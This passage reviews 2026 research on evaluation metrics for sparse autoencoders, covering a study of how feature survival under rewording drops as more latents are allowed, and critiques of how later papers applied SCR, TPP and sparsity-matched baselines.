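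In late 2026 researchers had not agreed on a replacement for the disputed metrics, and were adding new checks to them. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent stays active when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and raised the number of latents that could be active at once from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare feature survived rewording fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Most of the lost features had only just made the cut-off, so a small change in wording pushed them out. A change to the training raised the survival rate by about nine percentage points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes features should survive rewording, although a feature that represents a particular word should disappear when the word does.

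Researchers have changed their habits unevenly. Ghosh and colleagues' paper appeared in October 2026, five months after Chanin's audit, and still used SCR and TPP with SAEBench's default settings. It reported that TPP was "remarkably insensitive" to the amount of training data, though this may reflect TPP more than the data. *TRAIL-UKB* (November 2026), a study of a network that models how patients' diseases develop, did compare its SAE with several simpler alternatives, including a random one. But its SAE had about 18 units active at a time and the alternatives about 14, so even this comparison couldn't show which was better at equal sparsity.
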